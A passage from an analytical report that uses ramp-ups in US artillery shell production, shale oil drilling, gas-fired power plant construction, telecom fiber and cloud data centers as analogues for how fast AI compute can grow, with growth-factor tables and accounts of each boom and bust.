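Modern artillery shell production is an example of urgent demand with only partial mobilization. *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces fired about 8,000 American 155 mm shells a day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States was making about 14,000 a month, less than two days' supply. The Army set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025.

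US output of 155mm shells doubled in 2023, to more than 28,000 a month. Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month* quoted an official forecast of 70,000 to 80,000 a month by the end of 2024, but Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that production had stalled at 40,000. The later figures come from a July 2026 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which Altman (2026) quotes at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*.

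| Date | Shells a month | What the Army then expected |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | about 14,000 | – |
| Summer 2024 | 40,000 | 70,000–80,000 by the end of 2024 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by spring 2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | Metal parts for 71,000 by September 2026 |

Monthly output grew by a factor of about 1.26 a year from February 2022 to March 2026. The factor would have been only 1.7 even if the Army had met its goal on time. American output of military planes was already growing fast in 1940, and it grew by an average factor of 2.0 a year from then to 1944.

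Army Times (2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that the supply of steel shell bodies, not the factories that fill them with explosive, held back production. The Army had expected 30,000 shell bodies a month from a new General Dynamics plant in Mesquite, Texas. By March 2026 the plant had not made one that met the specifications, although the Army had spent $469 million on it.

The failure began as an attempt to save time. Repkon, a Turkish company, had a production line available for an older model of shell, and Army officials accepted a plan to adapt it because they expected this to be faster than ordering new equipment for the current model. ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former company and government employees, found that the Army ordered three such lines before anyone had shown that they could make the newer shell. After General Dynamics had missed eight deadlines,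 the Army stopped work on two of the lines in August 2025. General Dynamics has since agreed to invest more of its own money and, according to Bloomberg, will replace Repkon's machines.

European results vary just as much from plant to plant. According to UNN's *Новий завод Rheinmetall вже передав Україні десятки тисяч 155-мм снарядів* (2026), the German manufacturer Rheinmetall made tens of thousands of 155 mm shells for Ukraine in less than a year at its new plant in Unterlüß, and plans to reach a capacity of 350,000 a year in 2027. Its planned shell factory in Ukraine faces shutdown after more than two and a half years without producing a shell, according to GAU's *Rheinmetall's planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026).

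These cases are a useful warning about new plants and unproven equipment, but they don't show how fast industry can grow when a country puts as much as it can into production. The Army spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026), or less than 0.01% of American GDP a year, while aircraft purchases in the Second World War peaked at about 10% of prewar GDP. A government audit also found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck, 2026).

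Missile production is harder to ramp up than shell production. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes "multiyear lead times" for expanding production of advanced missiles. The manufacturer RTX plans to build more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year, and the Pentagon is committing to purchases for up to seven years. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told lawmakers in April 2026 that scaling up would take one to two years.

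Fox News reports a much longer estimate, that replacing some critical munitions at current production rates would take years and in some cases decades. The two estimates are compatible. Paparo was describing how long it takes to raise annual production, while the longer figure is how long it takes to refill a stock if production never rises. Suppose a military needs 10,000 missiles and its supplier makes 500 a year. At that rate, refilling the stock takes 20 years. If the supplier doubles its output in each of the next two years and then holds it at 2,000 a year, refilling it takes five and a half years.

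## The US shale oil boom of 2010–2014

Private companies paid for the American shale oil boom and no government set a production target, so the boom shows how fast an industry can grow when high prices are the main incentive. US crude output rose by 1.2 million barrels a day in 2014, the largest annual increase since records began in 1900 (US Energy Information Administration, *U.S. oil production growth in 2014 was largest in more than 100 years*, 2015). Most of the increase was tight oil, which is found in shale and other rocks so dense that the oil barely flows into an ordinary well.

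### Drilling one well at a time

To reach tight oil, a crew drills down to the oil-bearing layer and then sideways along it. The horizontal section touches far more of the rock than a vertical hole would. Another crew then pumps water, sand and chemicals into the well at high pressure, a process called hydraulic fracturing. The pressure cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so that oil can flow out.

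*The Unconventional Oil Supply Boom* (Newell and Prest, 2017) found that the horizontal section of a shale well was about a mile long on average. Wells took an average of 4.1 months from the start of drilling to the first oil, whereas Ford's Willow Run plant took about 17 months to deliver its first bomber. A shale well also costs millions of dollars, while an offshore project can cost billions. A company could drill a few wells, see how much oil they produced and then decide whether to drill more, while hundreds of other crews did the same elsewhere.

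The 4.1 months don't include the years gas producers spent learning to combine horizontal drilling with fracturing before oil companies adopted the method on a large scale.

### Output, rigs and output per rig

The table's output figures for 2010 come from EIA's *Tight oil production in Permian drives growth in onshore U.S. Lower 48 states production* (2025), those for 2012 from EIA's *Tight oil-driven production growth reduces need for U.S. oil imports* (2014), and those for 2014 from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2016* (2016). The rig counts are annual averages of rigs at work and come from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2016).

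| | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | Growth factor, 2010–2012 | Growth factor, 2012–2014 | Growth factor, 2010–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight oil output (million barrels a day) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Rigs drilling for oil | 591 | 1,357 | 1,527 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| All rigs, including gas | 1,546 | 1,919 | 1,862 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| Tight oil output per oil rig (barrels a day) | 1,350 | 1,680 | 2,800 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 1.20 |

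The output growth factors are approximate because the EIA has changed which rock formations it counts as tight oil. The oil rig count also includes some rigs that were drilling ordinary wells.

Oil output is a daily flow, but it comes from all the wells in use, old and new, so its growth is best compared with growth in the total stock of AI compute. Drilling is closer to the compute added each year.

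Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms can be added to divide the rise in output between its causes. From 2010 to 2014, the larger number of oil rigs accounts for 57% of the rise and higher output per rig for 43%. Extra rigs account for about 80% of the growth up to 2012 but only about 20% after that. *EIA Drilling Productivity Report* (Sieminski, 2013), a presentation by the agency's head, also attributed recent growth mainly to more efficient drilling and better wells.

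Output per rig rose much more than output per well, partly because older wells kept producing while the rigs moved on to new ones. Rigs also drilled each well faster. Newell and Prest put a tight oil well's initial output at 348 barrels a day on average for 2005–2015, and at close to 400 for the most recent wells. That improvement is much too small to explain a doubling of output per rig, so most of the boom came from drilling more wells.

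EIA also directly estimates how much new oil production an average rig adds each month. Its estimate for December 2013 was 241 barrels a day, as quoted by the Institute for Energy Research, and its *Drilling Productivity Report* (2014) gives 315 for November 2014. This 31% rise probably overstates the improvement, because EIA added a region between the two estimates and, as Gorgen (2014) explains in *Review of EIA oil production outlooks*, late data had made the earlier estimates for the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, too low.

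Much of the growth in oil drilling came from rigs switching from gas to oil. Between 2010 and 2014 the number of oil rigs rose by 936 while the number of gas rigs fell by 610. Shale drilling had made gas cheap, which gave drillers a reason to switch. The total number of working rigs in 2014 was slightly lower than in 2008. The boom is therefore good evidence of how fast companies can redirect an existing fleet but weak evidence of how fast they can build a new one.

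EIA's official outlooks from 2010, 2011 and 2012 underestimated US crude output in 2013 by 21% to 25%. According to Petroleum News' *EIA report* (2012), EIA expected in its 2012 outlook that eight major tight oil formations would produce 1.23 million barrels a day by 2035. Two of those formations were already producing 1.13 million in April 2012. Most of the data behind the outlook were from 2010 or earlier, which is a serious weakness when output is growing by 70% a year.

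### New wells that replace old ones

Newell and Prest found that output from tight oil wells fell by an average of 79% after 12 months and 87% after 24. As a simplified example of the effect on the whole industry, suppose a company drills ten wells every year, and each well averages 100 barrels a day in its first year, 35 in its second, 25 in its third and 20 in its fourth.

| Year | Output of new wells | Output lost from older wells | Total output | Share of new output that replaces losses |
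|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,350 | 65% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,600 | 75% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 80% |

By the fourth year, eight of the ten new wells only make up for what older wells have lost. To keep output growing at the same rate, the company must drill more wells each year or find better ones.

The real figures were similar. In October 2013, Sieminski reported that declines offset 69% of the new oil in six major regions. In the November 2014 *Drilling Productivity Report*, EIA projected that new wells in seven regions would add 420,000 barrels a day in December and that older wells would lose 295,000, or 70% of the gain. The industry had to drill intensively just to keep that share steady. AI chips stay useful for longer than new wells stay productive, but still only for a few years, so replacements would take a growing share of chip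 output if growth slowed.

### How drilling responded to price

Newell and Prest measured how strongly companies responded to the price of oil. They used records of about 164,000 wells that companies drilled between 2000 and 2015 in Texas, North Dakota, California, Oklahoma and Colorado. For each type of well they estimated

change in log wells started = Σ *β*ₗ × change in log expected revenue per well, *l* quarters earlier + controls

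where *l* runs from 0 to 3. The sum of the four coefficients is the percentage by which drilling rises when the price rises by 1%.

A simple comparison of drilling and oil prices could understate how much drilling responds to price. If drilling became cheaper, for example, companies would drill more, and the extra oil could push the price down. Newell and Prest therefore used an index of industrial raw material prices to isolate changes in the oil price that came mainly from demand.

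They found that a 1% higher price led to 1.6% more drilling for tight oil, with a wide 95% range of roughly 0.8% to 2.5%. About two-thirds of the increase came within the same quarter. In the year to the third quarter of 2015, the last in their data, the price fell by 46% and drilling fell by about 60%. That year alone would suggest that drilling changes by about 1.3% for each 1% change in price.

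Price had little effect once a company had started a well. Doubling the price would shorten the wait for the first oil by only about 9%, and existing wells barely increased their output. Nearly all the extra supply had to come from new wells.

Extra drilling also brought diminishing returns. In the published version of their study, Newell and Prest found that each 1% rise in price lowered output per well by 0.4%, so total supply rose by about 1.2% in the long run. In their simulation, a price rise from $50 to $80 a barrel added 0.6 million barrels a day after six months, 1.4 million after one year and 4.2 million after five. The first-year gain equals about 15% of total US output in 2015. The six-month gain was only a seventh of the five-year gain, even though the industry can add capacity within months.

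### Shortages, debt and the fall in prices

Several inputs ran short locally. The Institute for Energy Research notes that the wait between drilling a well and starting production depended partly on whether there were crews to prepare it and infrastructure to carry the oil away. Fracturing crews also needed large deliveries of sand. In North Dakota, where pipelines couldn't carry all the new oil, producers sent much of it by rail, which cost more but was quicker to arrange.

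Gas that came up with the oil also caused problems. Gorgen lists North Dakota's limits on flaring, or burning off unwanted gas, among the factors that could hold back production. In December 2013, work on a gas plant and bad weather led producers there to shut down wells that had been supplying about 30,000 barrels a day. Such problems delayed output but did not stop the boom, and growth in national output set its record in 2014.

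Many companies borrowed money to drill faster than their earnings allowed. This was risky because output from new wells fell steeply, so a company that stopped drilling soon lost much of the income it needed to repay its loans. The average price of American crude fell from $93 a barrel in 2014 to $49 in 2015. Companies cut spending, and dozens went bankrupt.

The number of oil rigs fell by 80%, from 1,596 in October 2014 to 320 in May 2016. Output fell later and by much less. It peaked in May 2015, seven months after the number of rigs did, and was only 8% lower that December, according to EIA's *Wells drilled since start of 2014 provided nearly half of Lower 48* (2016). New wells were still improving, and companies drilled more wells per rig, so the number of wells drilled in 2015 fell by 32% while the number of rigs fell by 47%. A forecaster who looked only at output would have noticed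 the collapse in investment more than half a year late.

Tight oil output recovered and reached 8.9 million barrels a day in 2024, but it grew by only about 8% a year over the decade from 2014. After prices collapsed again in 2020, many investors wanted companies to pay out cash before drilling more wells. Output in the Permian Basin grew more slowly than it had from 2017 to 2019, and output elsewhere fell by 15% between 2020 and 2024. Only 397 oil rigs were working in October 2025, a third fewer than at the 2022 peak. Production was still at a record, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *U.S. Rig Counts Drop as Oil and Gas Output Reaches Record Levels* (2025), which attributes the decline in rigs to lower prices, cost control and more efficient drilling.

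### Comparing shale with AI compute

The case record has the same six items as the aircraft record. The share of GDP is based on 2010 output valued at $71 a barrel, the average price from 2000 to 2015.

| Item | American tight oil, 2010–2014 |
|---|---|
| Starting base | 0.8 million barrels a day; about 15% of US crude output and 0.1% of GDP |
| Growth factor | 1.5 for output; 1.27 for oil rigs; 1.05 for all rigs |
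| Years sustained | At least four by output; oil rigs grew quickly only until 2012 |
| Who paid | Private companies, from oil sales, loans and investors' money |
| Limiting input | Local shortages of crews, transport and gas processing |
| How it ended | The oil price roughly halved; oil rigs fell by 80%, and output dipped before growing again |

Tight oil started small, as wartime aircraft production had. In 2014, when tight oil supplied about half of US crude, the country's total crude output grew by a factor of only 1.16, although the increase in barrels was a record. The growth factor of 1.5 therefore applies to a new branch of an old industry, which could use the existing rigs, crews and customers.

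The closest AI equivalent to drilling a well is installing servers in a data center that already has power. Companies can buy servers in small batches and put each batch to work within months. A chip fab is more like Willow Run, because it is a single large project that produces nothing until most of it is finished. The speed of shale drilling is therefore a poor guide to how fast chipmakers can add fabs.

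The rate of 1.5 is also below what was physically possible. Companies drilled the wells they expected to be profitable, and extra oil tended to lower the price they all received. A buyer willing to pay any price for oil might have obtained faster growth, at least until crews and equipment ran out.

Conditions in North America were also unusually favorable. Oil prices were high worldwide, but in 2014 the EIA described the United States and Canada as the only major producers of tight oil (Oil & Gas Journal, *EIA*, 2014). High prices alone were not enough elsewhere, so the American growth rate is a poor guide to what the same prices would achieve in a country without suitable rock and an experienced drilling industry.

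## The US gas-fired power plant boom of 1999–2003

American companies nearly doubled the country's gas-fired generating capacity in five years, from 180 gigawatts at the end of 1998 to 355 at the end of 2003. Private companies paid for this growth because they expected high prices, as they did in the shale boom. But a power plant resembles an AI data center more than an oil well does. It earns nothing until it is complete, and it needs large turbines that only a few manufacturers can make.

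### Why developers rushed to build

For most of the twentieth century, utilities owned most American power plants, and regulators set electricity prices that covered the utilities' approved costs. Restructuring in the 1990s let independent companies build plants and sell the electricity at market prices. A company that sells this way without a guaranteed buyer is called a merchant generator. EIA (2014) attributes the boom largely to independent producers responding to deregulation. These producers' share of gas-fired capacity rose from 9% in 1998 to 50% in 2003, although they bought some of these plants from utilities. According to EIA, utilities sold or transferred about 8 gigawatts of plants of all kinds in the first five months of 2000.

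Gas was cheap in the 1990s. The price at the well averaged $2.28 per thousand cubic feet for 1990–1999, little more than half the 1984 price after adjusting for inflation, according to Senate testimony by the EIA's deputy head (Gruenspecht 2006, *Statement of Howard Gruenspecht*). In 1987, Congress had also repealed a ban on burning gas in new power plants, and air pollution rules favored gas over coal.

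The technology had improved too. A combined-cycle plant captures the hot exhaust that a simple gas turbine releases and uses it to make steam, which drives a second turbine. New combined-cycle plants turned nearly 50% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with less than 30% for many older steam plants. They were also cheap and quick to build, and developers could add capacity in small increments close to cities. Banks and bond investors lent freely, often for plants that had no long-term contract to sell their output.

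Then wholesale electricity prices rose sharply in 2000 and 2001. Utilities' plans were a poor guide to how much building would follow. Utilities had reported plans for 38 gigawatts of new plants in 2000–2004, about a fifth of what the whole industry built from 2000 through 2003.

### Annual additions and growth rates

The table uses total gas-fired capacity from EIA's *Electric Power Annual 2006*. The net gain is the change in that total, so it equals new plants minus retirements and other adjustments.

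| Year | Gas-fired stock at year's end (GW) | Net gain (GW) | Growth factor of net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 180.3 | 3.8 | – |
| 1999 | 195.1 | 14.8 | 3.89 |
| 2000 | 219.6 | 24.5 | 1.65 |
| 2001 | 252.8 | 33.2 | 1.36 |
| 2002 | 312.5 | 59.7 | 1.80 |
| 2003 | 355.4 | 42.9 | 0.72 |
| 2004 | 371.0 | 15.6 | 0.36 |

Gas-fired capacity grew by a net 175 gigawatts in 1999–2003, which understates construction because it subtracts retirements. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2004 with Projections to 2025* (2004) reports 175 gigawatts of new gas plants in 2000–2003 alone, when the net gain was 160 gigawatts.

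The annual net gain in gas-fired capacity grew by an average factor of 2.0 a year from 1998 to its peak in 2002. That rate depends heavily on the starting year, because companies added very little in 1998, and starting from 1999 gives a factor of 1.6. Annual additions of new capacity across all fuels also grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, from 27 gigawatts in 2000 to 72 gigawatts in 2002, so 1.6 is the safer figure. Total gas-fired capacity was already large and grew by a factor of only 1.15 a year from 1998 to 2003.

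The United States had also built power plants on a similar scale before. Utilities added an average of 36 gigawatts a year in 1970–1974, and the industry did not exceed that pace until 2001. Part of the growth factor therefore reflects a recovery from the 1990s, when companies added only about 8 gigawatts a year.

### From turbine order to operation

The Sutter plant in northern California, with a capacity of about 540 megawatts, shows how long a project could take. Its developer, Calpine, applied for a permit in December 1997, received it 16 months later in April 1999, and began operating the plant 27 months after that, in July 2001. A company that started planning a plant when electricity prices jumped in 2000 could easily have finished it after prices had fallen.

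Waiting for turbines could add to the delay. Manufacturers can build only so many large turbines a year, so they sell slots in their production schedules. As the queue grew, developers reserved slots at General Electric and its competitors before they had permits, and sometimes before they had sites. A slot was valuable in itself because a developer could use it at whichever site was ready first or sell it.

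Speculative reservations make demand look larger than it is. Suppose a region needs one new plant and four developers compete to build it. Each reserves a turbine, because a developer with a permit but no turbine would lose to a rival that has both. The manufacturer receives four orders, but once the first plant opens, the other three developers no longer need their turbines. Longer queues worsen the problem because developers reserve earlier, when they know less about whether they will build.

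Manufacturers nevertheless raised their output enough to supply the boom. Of the 175 gigawatts of gas plants that EIA counts for 2000–2003, 110 were combined-cycle plants and 65 were simple turbines. Gas turbines supply about two-thirds of a combined-cycle plant's power, and steam turbines supply the rest, so American developers installed roughly 138 gigawatts of gas turbines in four years, or about 35 gigawatts a year. General Electric's main large model had been in service since 1990, so the company could produce more of a proven design, as aircraft makers had in 1940. Some of the turbines might otherwise have gone to other countries, so American installations probably grew faster than global turbine production.

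### The merchant power bust

The new plants opened into a market that no longer needed all of them. Electricity demand grew only modestly and wholesale prices fell. The price of gas then rose, which reduced the margin on each unit of electricity:

margin = electricity price − heat rate × gas price

A gas plant with 50% efficiency needs about 6.8 million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel to produce one megawatt-hour, which is its heat rate. Power Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days* (2006) puts the gas price at $2.50 per million Btu at the beginning of 2000, which implies a fuel cost of $17 per megawatt-hour. At the peak in December 2005, gas cost almost $15.50 per million Btu, or about $105 per megawatt-hour. Analysts expected a gas price of about $7 for 2006, which implies a fuel cost of $48 per megawatt-hour.

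Coal and nuclear plants had no such increase in fuel costs, and their owners were running them more intensively. EIA's *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011) reports that developers designed combined-cycle plants to run 50% to 70% of the time, but the plants ran only about 34% of the time in 2003. A plant that runs 34% of the time instead of 60% produces 43% less electricity, so its capital cost per megawatt-hour is about 76% higher. Gruenspecht calculated that if all the gas plants added since 1990 had run half the time, gas-fired generation would have grown more than three times as much by 2005 as it did.

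Merchant generators had no captive customers to cover these losses, and many had large debts. NRG Energy and Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in December 2005. Some modern merchant plants sold for 50 to 70 cents on the dollar, according to Power Magazine. A private equity fund agreed to buy about 6.1 gigawatts of Duke Energy's plants for $1.5 billion, or $245 per kilowatt.

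Developers cancelled projects and turbine orders, but plants already under construction kept opening. Companies added 48.8 gigawatts in 2003, according to EIA's *More than 60% of electric generating capacity installed in 2018 was fueled* (2019). That was the second-highest total of the boom, and no year from 2004 to 2018 exceeded 31.3 gigawatts. Power Magazine's figures, which run slightly higher than the EIA's, show additions falling from 77 gigawatts in 2002 to 20 in 2005. Turbine makers lost most of their American market within about three years, after they had enlarged their factories to serve it.

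The EIA still found surplus generating capacity in many regions in 2014. The plants became more useful when shale drilling made gas cheap again. Average use of combined-cycle plants rose in the second half of the 2000s, but by then many of the original investors had lost their money.

### Turbine makers and data-center demand, 2024–2026

Demand from data centers has again created a backlog of turbine orders, but manufacturers have expanded cautiously. GE Vernova, the energy company that General Electric spun off in 2024, set a target of producing 20 gigawatts of gas turbines a year by the third quarter of 2026. Utility Dive (2025) reported in October that the company's chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no justification yet for expanding beyond that.

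Two months later, in GE Vernova's *2025 Investor Update* (2025), Strazik described how to get about 4 more gigawatts from two existing factories. Half would come from a French plant that makes an older, less efficient turbine and needs no new investment. The other half would come from Greenville, South Carolina, where the company was installing about 400 new machines over two years and had negotiated normal weekend shifts with its workers. GE Vernova had money for a larger expansion but chose to use it in other ways, including returning $3.6 billion to shareholders in 2025, nearly as much as the $4 billion it had spent on capital equipment and research over two years.

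By August 2026 the plans had grown. The table draws on GE Vernova's production target and *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026).

| Manufacturer | Orders and reservations | Annual output | Expansion plan | Delivery of new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 20 GW (target for late 2026) | 30 GW a year in 2030 | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW (2026) | Capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines, after adding about 30 since 2025 | After about three years |
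| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | – | Twice its 2024 capacity | – |

GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together now aim to supply about as many gigawatts of turbines a year worldwide as American developers installed in an average year of the boom. Jaffe quotes an analyst who expects GE Vernova to build its extra 10 gigawatts of capacity only if future orders become firm. Mitsubishi's chief financial officer said that doubling capacity did not mean immediately seeking twice as many orders.

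A long backlog is a weaker reason to expand than it appears. GE Vernova's 116-gigawatt backlog would keep its factories busy for almost six years at 20 gigawatts a year, but for less than four at 30. Faster production uses up the backlog sooner, and the new machines and workers then depend on orders that nobody has placed yet. About half of GE Vernova's contracts in December 2025 were slot reservations rather than firm orders. Customers make down payments, which discourage casual reservations but do not guarantee that every buyer will build.

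The bust of the early 2000s is one plausible reason for this caution. General Electric misjudged turbine demand again in the 2010s and announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in 2017. Restraint is also profitable while turbines are scarce, and GE Vernova's slot reservations carry higher prices than its older orders. The evidence fits both fear of another bust and a wish to keep prices high, and either motive would slow expansion.

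Manufacturers expect demand to last longer this time. Siemens Energy executives told analysts in November 2026 that it could stay high through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). They also pointed to growing demand from industries other than data centers. But the same month, Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* described a slowdown in new orders.

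### Comparing gas plants with AI compute

| Item | American gas-fired power plants, 1999–2003 |
|---|---|
| Starting base | 180 GW at the end of 1998, or 23% of US generating capacity; net gain of 3.8 GW that year |
| Growth factor | 1.6 for annual net gains, 1999–2002 (2.0 from 1998); 1.15 for the stock, 1998–2003 |
| Years sustained | Four by net gains, 1999–2002 |
| Who paid | Mainly independent producers, largely with borrowed money |
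| Limiting input | Turbine production slots during the rush; demand for electricity by 2003 |
| How it ended | Low margins, cancelled orders and bankruptcies; annual additions fell by about three-quarters from 2002 to 2005 |

These growth factors count megawatts, so the comparable AI figure is growth in data-center power. They show that developers working on many sites at once can raise annual construction by more than half each year when manufacturers supply the main equipment. They are a poor forecast for gas power in the late 2020s, because the manufacturers are not planning to expand that fast. Going from 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 30 in 2030 is an annual growth factor of only 1.11. AI companies can outbid other turbine buyers for a while, but that doesn't increase the total number of turbines. Siemens Energy's chief executive said that data-center orders had led some other customers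 to postpone their decisions.

A supplier's unwillingness to expand can therefore limit a ramp-up even when its customers have plenty of money. A factory pays for itself over many years, while the customer may need its output urgently for only two or three. Customers can reduce the supplier's risk by paying for the factory themselves, as the American government did for aircraft, or by signing contracts that bind them even if their plans change. Anyone estimating a ramp-up should ask how many of a supplier's orders are binding and who would bear the loss if demand fell.

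An overbuild of AI compute would also keep less of its value than the overbuild of gas plants did. EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (2025) gives combined-cycle plants a design life of 25 to 30 years, long enough for demand and cheap gas to return. AI chips that stood idle for a decade would be nearly worthless, although their buildings and power connections could still be useful.

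## Telecom networks and cloud data centers before the AI boom

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies built long-distance networks much faster than customers could fill them. In the 2010s, cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, built hundreds of large data centers while the industry's total electricity use barely rose. In both cases, equipment improved so quickly that capacity grew far more than the number of cables or servers. AI computing capacity has likewise grown far more than the number of AI chips.

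### Laying fiber, 1996 to 2001

The new networks used optical fiber, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Situational Awareness puts telecom investment in 1996–2001 at nearly $1 trillion in 2024 dollars. American businesses' combined investment in computers, communications equipment and software grew 24% a year from 1995 to 2000, after adjusting for price changes.

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and traces it to changes in technology and regulation. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local phone markets to new companies, and many of them built their own networks. In an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Gerena quotes a consultant who saw companies in Washington, D.C., burying fiber next to cable a rival had laid the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging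 up the streets.

Digging a trench costs far more than the glass fiber laid in it, so a company that digs one usually lays many more strands than it needs at first. A strand is "dark fiber", and carries no data, until the company lights it by installing lasers and receivers at its ends.

Early systems sent one signal down each fiber. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many signals at once, each on laser light of a slightly different wavelength, or color. A device at one end merges the beams, and a device at the other end separates them again, much as a prism splits white light. A company can therefore multiply the capacity of a buried cable by changing its equipment, without digging:

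capacity = number of fibers × wavelengths per fiber × data rate per wavelength

Suppose a company replaces its equipment over five years and also lays more fiber on the same route. Data rates are in gigabits per second (Gb/s).

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Increase | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibers | 24 | 96 | 4-fold | 1.3 |
| Wavelengths per fiber | 1 | 40 | 40-fold | 2.1 |
| Data rate per wavelength (Gb/s) | 2.5 | 10 | 4-fold | 1.3 |
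| Capacity of the route (Gb/s) | 60 | 38,400 | 640-fold | 3.6 |

If traffic on the route starts at 30 Gb/s and doubles every year, it reaches 960 Gb/s in year 5, a 32-fold increase. An upgraded fiber carries 400 Gb/s, so three fibers are enough and the other 93 stay dark. The original 24 fibers, once upgraded, could carry ten times that traffic, so the company would have needed no new fiber.

The lit share in this example is 3%, slightly above widely quoted estimates for American fiber from 2001 and 2002. Such a low share exaggerates the waste, because adding spare strands to an open trench cost little. But the trenches were expensive, and several companies had often dug along the same route.

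### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Many investors and executives believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.6-fold a year. Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001) compared that belief with traffic records. The main American backbone, or long-distance trunk network, carried about 16 terabytes in December 1994. Two years later, American backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month, so traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996.

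Growth then slowed to roughly a doubling each year, the same rate as in the early 1990s. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate monthly traffic at 2,500–4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 20,000–35,000 in December 2000. Traffic therefore rose about 8-fold in three years, compared with the almost 2,000-fold rise that doubling every 100 days would have produced.

People could have caught the error with simple arithmetic. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 150 million American users would have been receiving about 5 megabits per second around the clock. That is about 90 times the top speed of the dial-up modems that most households still used.

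Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, traced the claim to an April 1998 paper from the US Department of Commerce, which credited the estimate to UUNET, a large backbone company. Three days later, Odlyzko added that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, so the claim seems to have begun when one company's capacity was mistaken for traffic on the whole internet. The error survived for years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999.

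People also believed that customers would quickly fill any new capacity. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to North America and announced that usage had risen briskly, with afternoon peaks above 80 of the available 90 megabits per second. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic from the United States had risen by less than a third, and that weekday use of the link had fallen from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%. The old link had held back some demand, but much less than the announcement implied.

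### Overbuild and bust

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, correctly forecast that demand would double about once a year, but it still filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Its mistake was to assume that rivals would keep struggling to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. The shortage was temporary, and rivals laid cables that competed for the same traffic.

Traffic was also a poor guide to revenue. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that American internet connections generated less than $25 billion in revenue in 2000, while cell phone companies earned about $49 billion from a tiny fraction of the traffic. Carriers could fill their networks with data and still earn too little to repay their loans.

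The bust began in 2000. According to Noam (2006), telecom companies worldwide had accumulated over $1 trillion in debt, and their stocks lost $4 trillion in value. Capital investment fell by half and equipment manufacturing collapsed before the industry stabilized in 2004. The damage spread beyond telecom, and American business investment in computers, communications equipment and software fell by nearly 11% in 2001 after adjusting for price changes.

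How long such a glut lasts depends on how fast demand grows. If traffic doubles every year, it catches up with a 32-fold surplus in five years, or later if equipment keeps improving. Coffman and Odlyzko thought in 2001 that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years. In the slides *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko expected a long glut and thought other limits would matter more, such as the "last mile" of cable to each customer. Companies had overbuilt long-distance routes while many homes still had slow connections.

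### Cloud data centers in the 2010s

In 2018 the telecom industry still invested more than twice as much as large cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but telecom spending had been flat for three years while theirs was rising fast. These companies run "hyperscale" data centers, which deliver online services at massive scale.

The market research firm Synergy counted 504 hyperscale sites in September 2019, according to ComSoc Technology Blog's *Synergy Research Group* (2019). That was three times as many as at the beginning of 2013, a growth factor of 1.18 a year. Synergy Research Group's *Microsoft, Amazon and Google Account for Over Half of Today's 600 Hyperscale* (2021) gives 597 sites at the end of 2020, more than double the number five years earlier, or growth by a factor of at least 1.15 a year. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* reports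 that the number doubled again in the five years to the end of 2024. Total capacity grew faster than the number of sites because new sites were larger. It doubled in less than four years, a factor of at least 1.19 a year.

Each of these rates compares two figures from the same release. Comparing figures from different releases is riskier. Synergy counted 439 sites in early 2019 and says companies opened 111 more in 2019 and 2020. That adds up to 550 sites, not 597, so Synergy probably revised its earlier counts.

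The number of hyperscale sites that companies opened fell from 59 in 2019 to 52 in 2020, when the pandemic caused some delays. Another 219 were in planning or construction at the end of 2020, about four years' worth at that pace. More than 70% of hyperscale sites were in buildings that the companies leased or that partners owned, so property developers did much of the construction and shared the risk.

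Capital spending grew faster than the number of sites, but unevenly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each spent $10–12 billion in 2016, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (2017) from Platformonomics, a blog that adds up the companies' reported totals. The figures below come from the blog's 2018, 2020 and 2021 updates.

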